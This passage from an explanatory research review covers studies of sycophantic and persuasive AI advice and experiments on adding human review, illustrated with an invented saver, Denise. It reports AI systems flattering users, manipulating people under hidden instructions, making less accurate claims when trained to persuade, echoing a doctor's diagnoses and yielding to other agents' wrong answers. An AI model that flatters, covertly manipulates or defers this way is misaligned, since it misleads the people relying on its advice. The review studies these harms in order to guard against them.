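Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved, without a no-advice group, so the difference in ratings does not show whether approval raised them or disapproval lowered them. For example, people who talked to nobody might rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If the flattering AI left that rating at 5 and the disapproving one lowered it to 4, the experiment would show a one-point difference even though flattery had no effect. The difference would be the same if the rating without advice were 4, flattery raised it to 5, and disapproval had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann included a no-advice group, but no AI designed to disagree.

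In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people consider interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, those who had talked to a flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This suggests that the differences in Cheng's experiments came partly from the non-flattering AI's disapproval. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval, so the neutral AI may also have been somewhat flattering.

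The two studies agree where they make similar comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic AI left people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary AI did. More sycophantic advice moved people towards their own side in both studies, but in the second study the information in the advice at least offset this effect.

The studies also measured different outcomes and involved different kinds of decisions. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked how people felt and what they intended to do, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most of which affected participants' pay. An AI advising on a quarrel has only one side's account and little to look up, while a tax bill has a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but sharing $3 with a stranger involves much less pride than a fight with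 a sister. Denise's tax question resembles their tasks, and an AI would probably help her with it. Her restaurant plan is closer to the quarrel, because the chatbot knows the nephew only through her description.

The studies also seem to disagree about how much flattery people want. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Both results could be true if people like roughly the amount of flattery ordinary chatbots already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found all of them sycophantic, with no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

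### Preferred advice that changed little

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues showed that people can also rate an adviser highly without changing their decision. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. Chance could explain these differences, but with about 140 people per group, the results are also compatible with AI advice having cut donations by up to about £10.

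The recommendations may explain why so little changed. When asked directly how to split the prize, the model gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, when it suggested a sum, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. The model had accommodated the user's own view, and advice like this does harm mainly by failing to correct a mistake.

### AI that sets out to persuade

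AI is much more influential when it is instructed to change people's minds, which the AI in the donation experiment was not. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

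*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and stood to win cash prizes. AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Its advantage in the debates seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were accurate. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 claims, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's messages might therefore make it less persuasive without any human reviewer.

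*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the experiment closest to the case of Denise's gold. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one after talking to an AI with hidden instructions to favour one of them. They were more likely than people who read one-sided information cards to switch to the fund the AI favoured and to stake bonus money on their strategy. An AI told not to deceive anyone produced about as many switches as one told to manipulate. The AI conversations did not significantly change how many investors asked to discuss their plan with a professional adviser. Results in the health task were more mixed.

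In everyday use, an AI has fewer chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a working chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had one openly persuasive conversation. About 40% of the covert persuasion group never encountered the arguments. This is reassuring about covert influence on subjects that people seldom raise, but less so about Denise's case, because she raised the subject of her savings herself.

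### How much persuasion survives a wait

A waiting period can protect someone from persuasion if the effect fades or new information arrives before the deadline. Several of these researchers contacted participants again later, which shows how much of the effect fades on its own. Velez and colleagues did this in a side experiment where participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view.

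| Study | What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political views | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political views | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations, on a new decision | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

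All of these follow-ups came more than fourteen days after the persuasion. If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, at least that much should remain after two weeks. Fading at a constant rate would leave about 65%, but the true figure is probably lower because the effect seems to fade fastest at first. A constant rate would have left almost nothing after ten months, yet 14% remained. On these figures, a fourteen-day wait would remove between a third and three-fifths of the persuasion.

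A shorter wait may achieve part of this. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to make them within a day of the final survey. The effect was 0.059 among people whose conversations had done so within a week of it. The two groups overlap, and people's choice of topics determined which group they were in, so this only hints that much of the fading happens within days.

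Some effects last. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people after a conversation that encouraged them to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The effect was just as large 14 days later. It may have lasted because the conversation changed how people thought about their own judgement rather than their view on one issue. A chatbot that convinced Denise she was a gifted investor might have a similarly lasting effect, though none of these studies tested that.

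These figures are averages, so when persuasion fades by half, half the people won't necessarily change their minds. Denise may go through with the transfer even if only a small part of the original effect remains. Unlike Denise, participants had no particular reason to return to the AI's arguments. The effect of good advice may also fade as fast as that of bad advice. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so there is little reason to expect a wait to weaken only the inaccurate ones. Baldinger's investors, for example, might have lost some of their enthusiasm for a sensible index fund.

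The donation result is a reason to put the waiting period before the decision takes effect. Months later, people whom the AI had persuaded were no more generous than anyone else, but they had already given the money away. Some might have kept it if they had had to wait first. A right to cancel afterward would have required them to notice that their feelings had changed and ask for the money back. Studies of existing cooling-off rules can show how often people do that.

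The effects of flattery may be different. Cheng et al. and Conlon and Schwardmann took their main measurements right after the conversation, so their results can't show how long the effects last. Denise wanted to invest in the restaurant before the chatbot praised the idea, so she will still want to invest if the effect of the praise wears off in two weeks.

### Long relationships, vulnerable users and irreversible choices

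Most of these conversations lasted between three and twenty minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment that comes closer to an ongoing relationship. They assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI conversations. Compared with the neutral group, people assigned the flattering AI became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to take personal questions to it instead of to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent no less time with other people.

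In another experiment, with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to think of someone they would normally confide in. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and expected that person to take more effort to understand them. The effects were small, but they are a problem for voluntary review, because the people who have received the most flattery may feel the least need to ask anyone else. The flattering AI in the three-week study kept no memory of earlier sessions. A chatbot that remembers a year of conversations about Denise's nephew could have a stronger effect, or she might learn to discount its praise, as Conlon and Schwardmann suspect regular users do.

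Participants in these studies were mostly adults who had signed up for online research. The average result can hide severe harm to a few people, such as someone in a mental health crisis or an older person whom a relative is pressing for money. Evidence about such people has to come largely from records of real conversations, because it would be unethical to assign them to a chatbot that encourages their most harmful ideas.

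The same ethical limit prevents experiments from testing irreversible choices. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and the most their investors could lose was part of a small bonus. The laboratory results may be too pessimistic if people think harder when a pension or an operation is at stake, but Luettgau and colleagues found that most people reported following the chatbot's high-stakes advice too, and that following its personal advice did not improve their well-being. Even a tiny average effect can be serious when a choice is irreversible. If a conversation persuades one patient in a hundred to refuse an operation that would have saved their life, that patient is not helped by the persuasion fading within a month.

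## Experiments that add human judgement to AI advice

Most participants in the experiments described so far had only the AI to consult. A smaller group of studies adds a second judgement, either from another person or from the decision-maker before they see the AI's answer. These studies are the most direct tests of independent review. They measure over-reliance, which is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. Researchers can count these errors only if they know the correct answer, so the tasks tend to resemble quiz questions more than decisions like the one about Denise's pension.

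### A second opinion every time

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw an answer from another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

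All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and none significantly changed accuracy. With the workers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants avoided about three more of its mistakes per 100 reviews but rejected between four and five more of its correct answers. At those rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time.

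The experiment was a hard test of second opinions because the people giving them weren't very good at the task. Their rates of agreement with the AI imply that the best group was right about 72% of the time and the worst about 42%, which is worse than a coin toss. A competent planner should do better than that on Denise's tax bill.

Participants also took a median of only 176 seconds over the whole experiment, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so few can have read the reviews properly. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a rough sign that the AI was unreliable, without working out who was right. Someone with $420,000 at stake would presumably take longer, but might still use this shortcut if they couldn't judge the tax question.

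In the second experiment, with 516 participants, the researchers reused the human answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. The same shortcut would explain this result, because people who treat disagreement as a general warning would respond in much the same way whoever disagreed.

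The same human answers appeared under both labels, so the experiment tested how people react to a label. It does not show that a second chatbot is as good a reviewer as a person. A real second chatbot would often have made the same mistakes as the first, and its agreement would then have given people no reason to look again.

### Second opinions on request

The third experiment, with 336 people, replaced the automatic second opinion with a button for requesting one. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly. But only 75 of them, a little over a third, ever used it.

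The results looked better among people who asked for second opinions. Lu and colleagues took 31 people who had requested opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI more often, and matched them with similar people who had no button for requesting one. Over-reliance on the AI was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant increase in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people whose second opinions came from workers who usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance rose as well.

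Requests may help because people have some sense of when the AI is wrong. Those who used the button pressed it slightly more often on reviews the AI had misjudged. In the group with more agreeable workers, for example, they pressed it on 51% of those reviews and 47% of the others. This is weak evidence, and the comparison is also flawed because matching people on education and similar traits doesn't match them on effort. The people who pressed the button may simply have been the ones reading the reviews.

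Even on the favourable reading, this result applies only to people who wanted a check. Nearly two-thirds of the participants, like Denise, never asked for one, even though it was free and took one click.

### A second human only for disagreements

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets to test the disagreement rule, in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. They compared it with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final choice. The datasets contained 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The people had diagnosed skin cancer, looked for lesions in colonoscopy videos, sorted beer and book reviews, spotted fake hotel reviews, deepfakes and false headlines, or predicted whether an offender would be rearrested.

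The rule was more accurate than a person advised by the AI in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It required a second human in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews. When the AI's answers were explained to the advised person, the rule was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three in which it was less accurate all involved the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

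For preventing harm, the average matters less than what happened when the AI was wrong. In those cases the rule was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice. When the AI was right, as it was 77% of the time, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate. Both figures come from the way disagreements ended:

| Disagreement | Ordinary advice: person ends up right | Disagreement rule: second human ends up right |
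|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

An advised person who disagrees with a wrong AI already has the right answer and only has to stick with it. The second human has to find that answer from scratch, in a case the AI has just got wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, second humans would do as well on these cases as on any others. They were right only 47% of the time, so people evidently tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

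The advised people were not especially good at spotting bad advice, either. They rejected wrong answers 80% of the time, but they also rejected right ones 66% of the time. Most of their protection from bad advice came from stubbornness, which also kept them from benefiting from good advice.

Whether the rule is worth using therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In every 100 decisions, people disagreed with a correct AI about 21 times and with a wrong one about 13 times. With the rule, people accepted about eight more of the AI's correct answers than with ordinary advice, and about four more of its mistakes. If accepting a mistake does about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, the benefit disappears. Based on the overall accuracy figures, which also include cases where the person and the AI agreed, it disappears at closer to three times as much harm.

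In the earlier invented example, a harmful plan lost five times as much as a good one gained. With those stakes, if a chatbot's mistakes are mostly approvals of bad plans, ordinary advice to a stubborn person would be safer than the more accurate rule.

The second human's skill makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by skill in the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI. People in the bottom third did 17 points better under the rule than with AI advice if the second human came from the top third, but 1 point worse if the second human also came from the bottom third. This favours calling a planner over calling whichever relative is available, at least for questions that planners are good at.

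All these teams were simulated. Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given alone, paired each person with the others who had judged the same case, and calculated what the rule would have decided. The second person never knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. A real reviewer who knew this might take more care, or might guess that the AI is usually right and side with it. The AI also gave its advice as a verdict or a probability, not in a long conversation that could have persuaded people.

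### Answering before seeing the advice

One arrangement makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Each participant judged some pairs alone, some with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and some by answering first and seeing the AI's answer only if it differed.

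Both kinds of AI help improved on no help, and the difference between them was not significant. People who answered first were 93.2% accurate, slightly better than the AI alone, compared with 92.3% for people who saw the AI's answer from the start. Those who answered first followed wrong AI advice less often, in 0.9% of all decisions instead of 2.1%. But in another 1.9% they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and they had no reason to look again. In total, they agreed with a wrong AI answer more often than people who saw it immediately.

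The three studies so far give quite different results depending on whether the AI was right. The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Those for Kokje and colleagues are calculated from their breakdown of errors.

| Study | Arrangement | Compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Second opinion every time, from workers who usually agreed with the AI | AI advice alone | −6 | +12 |
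| Berger and colleagues | Second human only on disagreement | AI advice alone | +10 | −12 |
| Kokje and colleagues | Own answer first, AI's answer only on disagreement | AI's answer shown at once | +2 | −9 |

Always showing people a second opinion made them more sceptical of the AI in general. The two arrangements that depend on disagreement made final answers follow the AI more closely, including when it was wrong. The disagreement rule looks best on average accuracy but ranks last on protection against bad advice, which is the purpose of a review requirement.

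Committing to an answer also makes people reluctant to change it. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals recorded a diagnosis before seeing advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The share ranged from 56% for specialists reading spinal X-rays to 87% for radiologists reading knee scans. The advice still raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, but the professionals missed much of the possible gain by ignoring correct advice.

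Estimates are easier to adjust than yes-or-no answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved, on average, about halfway to the AI's figure, and further under time pressure. This suggests that rushed reviewers are less independent even after recording their own view.

Confidence also matters when people decide whether to accept an AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but the pattern is unsurprising.

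Answering first would help Denise with the gold but do very little about the restaurant. If she had written down her plan on Sunday morning, it would not have included gold, and comparing it with her plan that evening would have shown her how far the chatbot had moved her. But she has wanted to invest in the restaurant for a year, so her morning note and evening plan would match on the restaurant, and she would feel sure of both.

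Methods that force people to think first, known as cognitive forcing, don't always work even on simpler tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews these methods and cites an experiment with 373 people in which three of the methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to the review, nobody has yet tested cognitive forcing against manipulation in a long AI conversation.

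A very short pause can improve decisions if it comes at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. They relied less on wrong advice and made more accurate decisions. For people with low trust, a ten-second delay before the recommendation appeared made no difference. Ten seconds is long enough to reconsider a prediction but too short to examine a pension transfer.

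### When the AI sees the first answer

Who answers first affects the AI too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to use a customised GPT-4 in one of two ways on difficult cases based on real patients. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other group wrote down their own diagnoses first, pasted them into the system with the case, and then revised their answers.

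The doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both scores were well above the 75% that the answer-first doctors scored before seeing the AI's output. On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first may have protected these doctors from some bad advice, but not enough to outweigh the good advice they missed.

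Another problem with answering first was that the doctor's diagnoses influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, which Conlon and Schwardmann also found in models newer than GPT-4.

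Denise should therefore keep her morning note in a drawer or with her planner, because if she pasted it into the chat, the chatbot's agreement would look like confirmation.

### What the reviewer should see

The same problem arises when the planner reads the chatbot's recommendation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a series of ten experiments, people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences while an AI assistant gave them different kinds of help. People who saw the assistant's verdict and its confidence relied too much on the assistant, while those who saw only search results and relevant evidence did not.

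*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar result on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points on questions it had got wrong, where it most needed help. The 5-point gain could have been due to chance. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, and their results didn't show this imbalance.

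AI advice also affects experts. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI support, they flagged 318 of the 379 cancers and raised 126 false alarms. With it, they flagged 295 cancers, 23 fewer, and raised 57 false alarms, 69 fewer. The AI alone would have flagged 261 cancers with 15 false alarms, so on both counts the radiologists had moved towards the AI. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, the reduction in false alarms would matter much more than in this sample.

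Radiologists have tried the compromise suggested earlier, in which the reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read the images without the AI's results, then saw those results at a later meeting to settle doubtful cases. Denise's planner could read her account statements, the tax rules and the nephew's books, and write down a view before opening the chat. Comparing that view with the planner's final one would show whether the chatbot's reasoning had changed the planner's mind.

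### Letting the AI choose which cases get two readers

A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden tested sharing the work of breast screening between radiologists and AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, AI software rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas in the riskier examinations.

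With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. In an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI arrangement cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is good evidence that a system can reserve a second expert for the riskiest cases without worsening the average result.

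The trial is weaker evidence that the second expert made the difference, because the AI changed both how many people read each image and what they saw, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. The readers also weren't strictly independent of the AI.

The detection rate also overstates how much harm the system had prevented by the time of the analysis. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but cancers found between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, and chance could explain that difference. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, though others might never have caused any trouble.

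Other screening programmes divide the work differently. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, which the same review covers, an AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German "safety net" that uses the answer-first arrangement in real clinics. After a radiologist judges an image normal, an alert appears if the AI has rated it highly suspicious. These alerts led to the discovery of 204 cancers.

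A chatbot would be much worse than the screening software at identifying which decisions need a second person. The software learned from images, and its score doesn't depend on what the patient hopes to hear. The chatbot's input includes hours of Denise's enthusiastic messages about the restaurant. If it had to rate the risk of its own advice, it would probably rate the restaurant as safe for the same reasons it praised the plan. A separate program given only the amount, the investment and the penalty for withdrawing would be closer to what the Swedish trial tested.

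### Decisions without an answer key

Every result in this section depends on someone knowing the right answer. A film review counted as positive if its writer had given the film a high star rating. Other experiments used facts such as whether two photographs showed the same man or whether an offender was rearrested within three years. The study by Everett and colleagues comes closest to ordinary advice, because the next steps for a patient had no predefined answer and experienced doctors had to grade them.

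Parts of Denise's decision also have correct answers, such as how much tax she would owe on a withdrawal and whether her nephew's restaurant made a profit last year. Other parts have none, such as how much of her retirement savings she should risk for someone she loves. The same is true of whether to leave a marriage, move abroad to care for a parent, or give up a secure job for a more interesting one. Such a choice may later look wise or foolish, but nobody can see how the alternative would have turned out.

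When two people disagree about whether a review is positive, at least one of them is wrong, but Denise and her planner may disagree about the restaurant only because one cares more about the nephew, even if they agree on every fact. A second human who settled the matter, as in Berger's rule, would replace her priorities with someone else's. That is a reason to keep review of these questions advisory, even where binding review of the tax calculation would be reasonable.

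It also suggests dividing the decision, as some participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did with their questions. The planner could work out the tax, check the restaurant's accounts and calculate what Denise would have to live on if it closed, all without seeing the chatbot's assessment of the plan. Denise would then decide whether she could accept that income. No experiment here tested this division on a personal decision, but the evidence for adding a second person is strongest for the kind of work the planner would do.

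Researchers are beginning to study decisions that are harder to score. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a registered trial that ran from June to November 2026, aimed to recruit at least 200 people with leadership responsibilities and give them three management cases involving uncertainty. One group answered each case before receiving AI advice. The results, which are not yet available, should show how far AI advice moves experienced managers from their first answers, but it will be much harder to establish whether the managers were right to change them.

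## Laboratory research on advice and group decisions

Many experiments on AI advice borrow their design, which psychologists call the judge–adviser system, from older research on how people use each other's opinions. One person, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Often the judge sees only a number on a screen, so the adviser's charm and arguments have no influence and researchers can measure how far the judge's answer moves.

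In a sample question from Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, the judge thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser's answer is 1830. Suppose the judge settles on 1885. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's answer that the judge has covered:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.27

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway toward it, and 1 means the judge adopted it. The canal opened in 1869, so this judge reduced an error of 36 years to 16. Moving halfway would have reduced it to less than two years.

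Yaniv's 30 students also gave advice an average weight of 0.27, although their advisers were other students who knew at least as much as they did. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Giving it the higher weight that would have been best on average would have reduced the error by only another 3 to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this habit egocentric discounting. In the largest summary of the research, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39, though they suspect that unpublished studies would lower it. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

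Denise wants to put $210,000 into the restaurant. If the planner thinks she can afford to lose at most $20,000, she would invest about $159,000 if she gave the planner's advice a weight of 0.27, and about $119,000 if she gave it a weight of 0.48. These weights are averages, and many people don't compromise at all. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were about 0.3 or less and 22% were about 0.7 or more.

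Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. If he is right, a flattering chatbot should make the problem worse, because it spent a Sunday giving Denise reasons for her own side. None of these experiments tested that, but Yaniv's argument suggests that the planner should give the reasons for the $20,000 as well as the number.

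Discounting advice can be reasonable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where trusting too easily can do them serious harm. For example, it is reasonable to discount a financial planner's advice somewhat if the planner earns commission on a rival investment.

### When the reviewer flatly disagrees

The planner's figure is far from Denise's, and Yaniv found that people give distant advice less weight. In the second study, the more knowledgeable half of the participants gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable half showed no clear pattern in that study, but their weights fell with distance in the next one.

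Softening an objection can reduce its effect on a decision, even if the softer version is given more weight. If the planner says $150,000 and Denise gives that a weight of 0.33, she cuts her investment by about $20,000. If the planner says $20,000 and she gives that a weight of only 0.17, she cuts it by about $32,000.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, also found in six experiments that the further advice was from people's first answer, the further they moved towards it, even when the advice was more than double their own figure. Participants gave distant advice slightly less weight, but in the combined data this drop could have been chance. A reviewer therefore seems to lose little by being blunt, at least when the disagreement is about a number. Personal judgments, such as telling someone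 that their nephew is a bad businessman, may be different.

Schultze and colleagues also found that people mostly ignored advice very close to their own estimates. In the fifth experiment, participants left their answer unchanged about 80% of the time when the advice was closest. But agreement made them more confident. This matters for research on sycophancy, because the weight of advice can't detect that gain in confidence. If Denise says $210,000 and the chatbot agrees, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. She keeps her figure but will be surer of it when she meets the planner.

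Chatbots may have the opposite weakness. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have in response to opposing advice, but only slightly too far in response to supporting advice. If Denise pastes the planner's objection into the chat, the chatbot may give way at once, then give way again when she argues back.

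Adding more reviewers may do less than expected to counter the discounting of advice, because people may ignore the reviewers who disagree with them most. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) studied people who received several opinions. They tended to disregard the opinions furthest from their own, and gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight.

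A reviewer's record also affects how people treat their advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. In the invented example of 1,000 savers, 90 of the planner's 150 objections were to good plans. Savers who ignored those objections and did well will remember that the planner was wrong and tell their friends.

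### Estimates made in view of other estimates

Recording a view before hearing anyone else's is the standard protection against copying. In an experiment that shows why, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Only some students saw the others' estimates between rounds. Seeing them made the students' estimates more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group's average more accurate.

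An invented example shows how this can happen. Four relatives estimate the value of a share in the restaurant at $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. The true value is $70,000. After comparing notes, they revise their estimates to $45,000, $50,000, $50,000 and $55,000. The average is still $50,000, so it is no more accurate than before, but the range no longer includes the true value. Someone who sees only the revised figures is likely to think the family has established the value quite precisely.

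The relatives have improved in one respect, since their average individual error has fallen from $25,000 to $20,000. In a reply to Lorenz and colleagues, Farrell (2011) showed that social influence had likewise helped the individuals in their experiment, though not the crowd. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) contradict the original finding more directly. They found that exchanging estimates improved the group's average when everyone had similar influence, because people further from the truth revised more. When one central person influenced everybody else, the average could move towards or away from the truth, depending on that person's estimate.

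Talking is therefore not bad in itself, but it becomes a problem when the same source has reached everyone first, as when Denise, her nephew and her planner have all consulted the same chatbot. Writing down a figure before seeing the chatbot's answer protects the planner from its influence and still allows a conversation afterwards.

AI reviewers need the same protection. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave models a problem and told them that other AI agents had agreed on an answer, which was wrong. With two such agents, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks, and sometimes the model worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt the wrong answer. Accuracy fell more when the other agents came from the model's own family than when they were a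 mixed group. Someone who asks three chatbots in turn, and tells each what the last one answered, may get only one independent opinion.

Recording a view first can make it harder to combine opinions well. In experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people who could form their own estimate of a food's calories made worse use of other people's estimates than people who didn't know which food the estimates described, and so had no view of their own to defend. Recording a view first therefore suits the planner, who supplies a separate judgement, better than it suits Denise, who has to weigh the two.

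### Facts that only one person knows

Two people who form their views separately can still miss the same problem if neither has the information needed to notice it. The classic research on this uses a hidden profile, a task in which the best option looks worse than another until group members combine the facts they hold separately.

Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member read all of it, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read only some of the candidate's good points, though together the members had every fact and could share them in discussion. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate. Their discussions mostly went over what everybody already knew.

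This result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups and found that groups with information scattered among their members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Whether the groups met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

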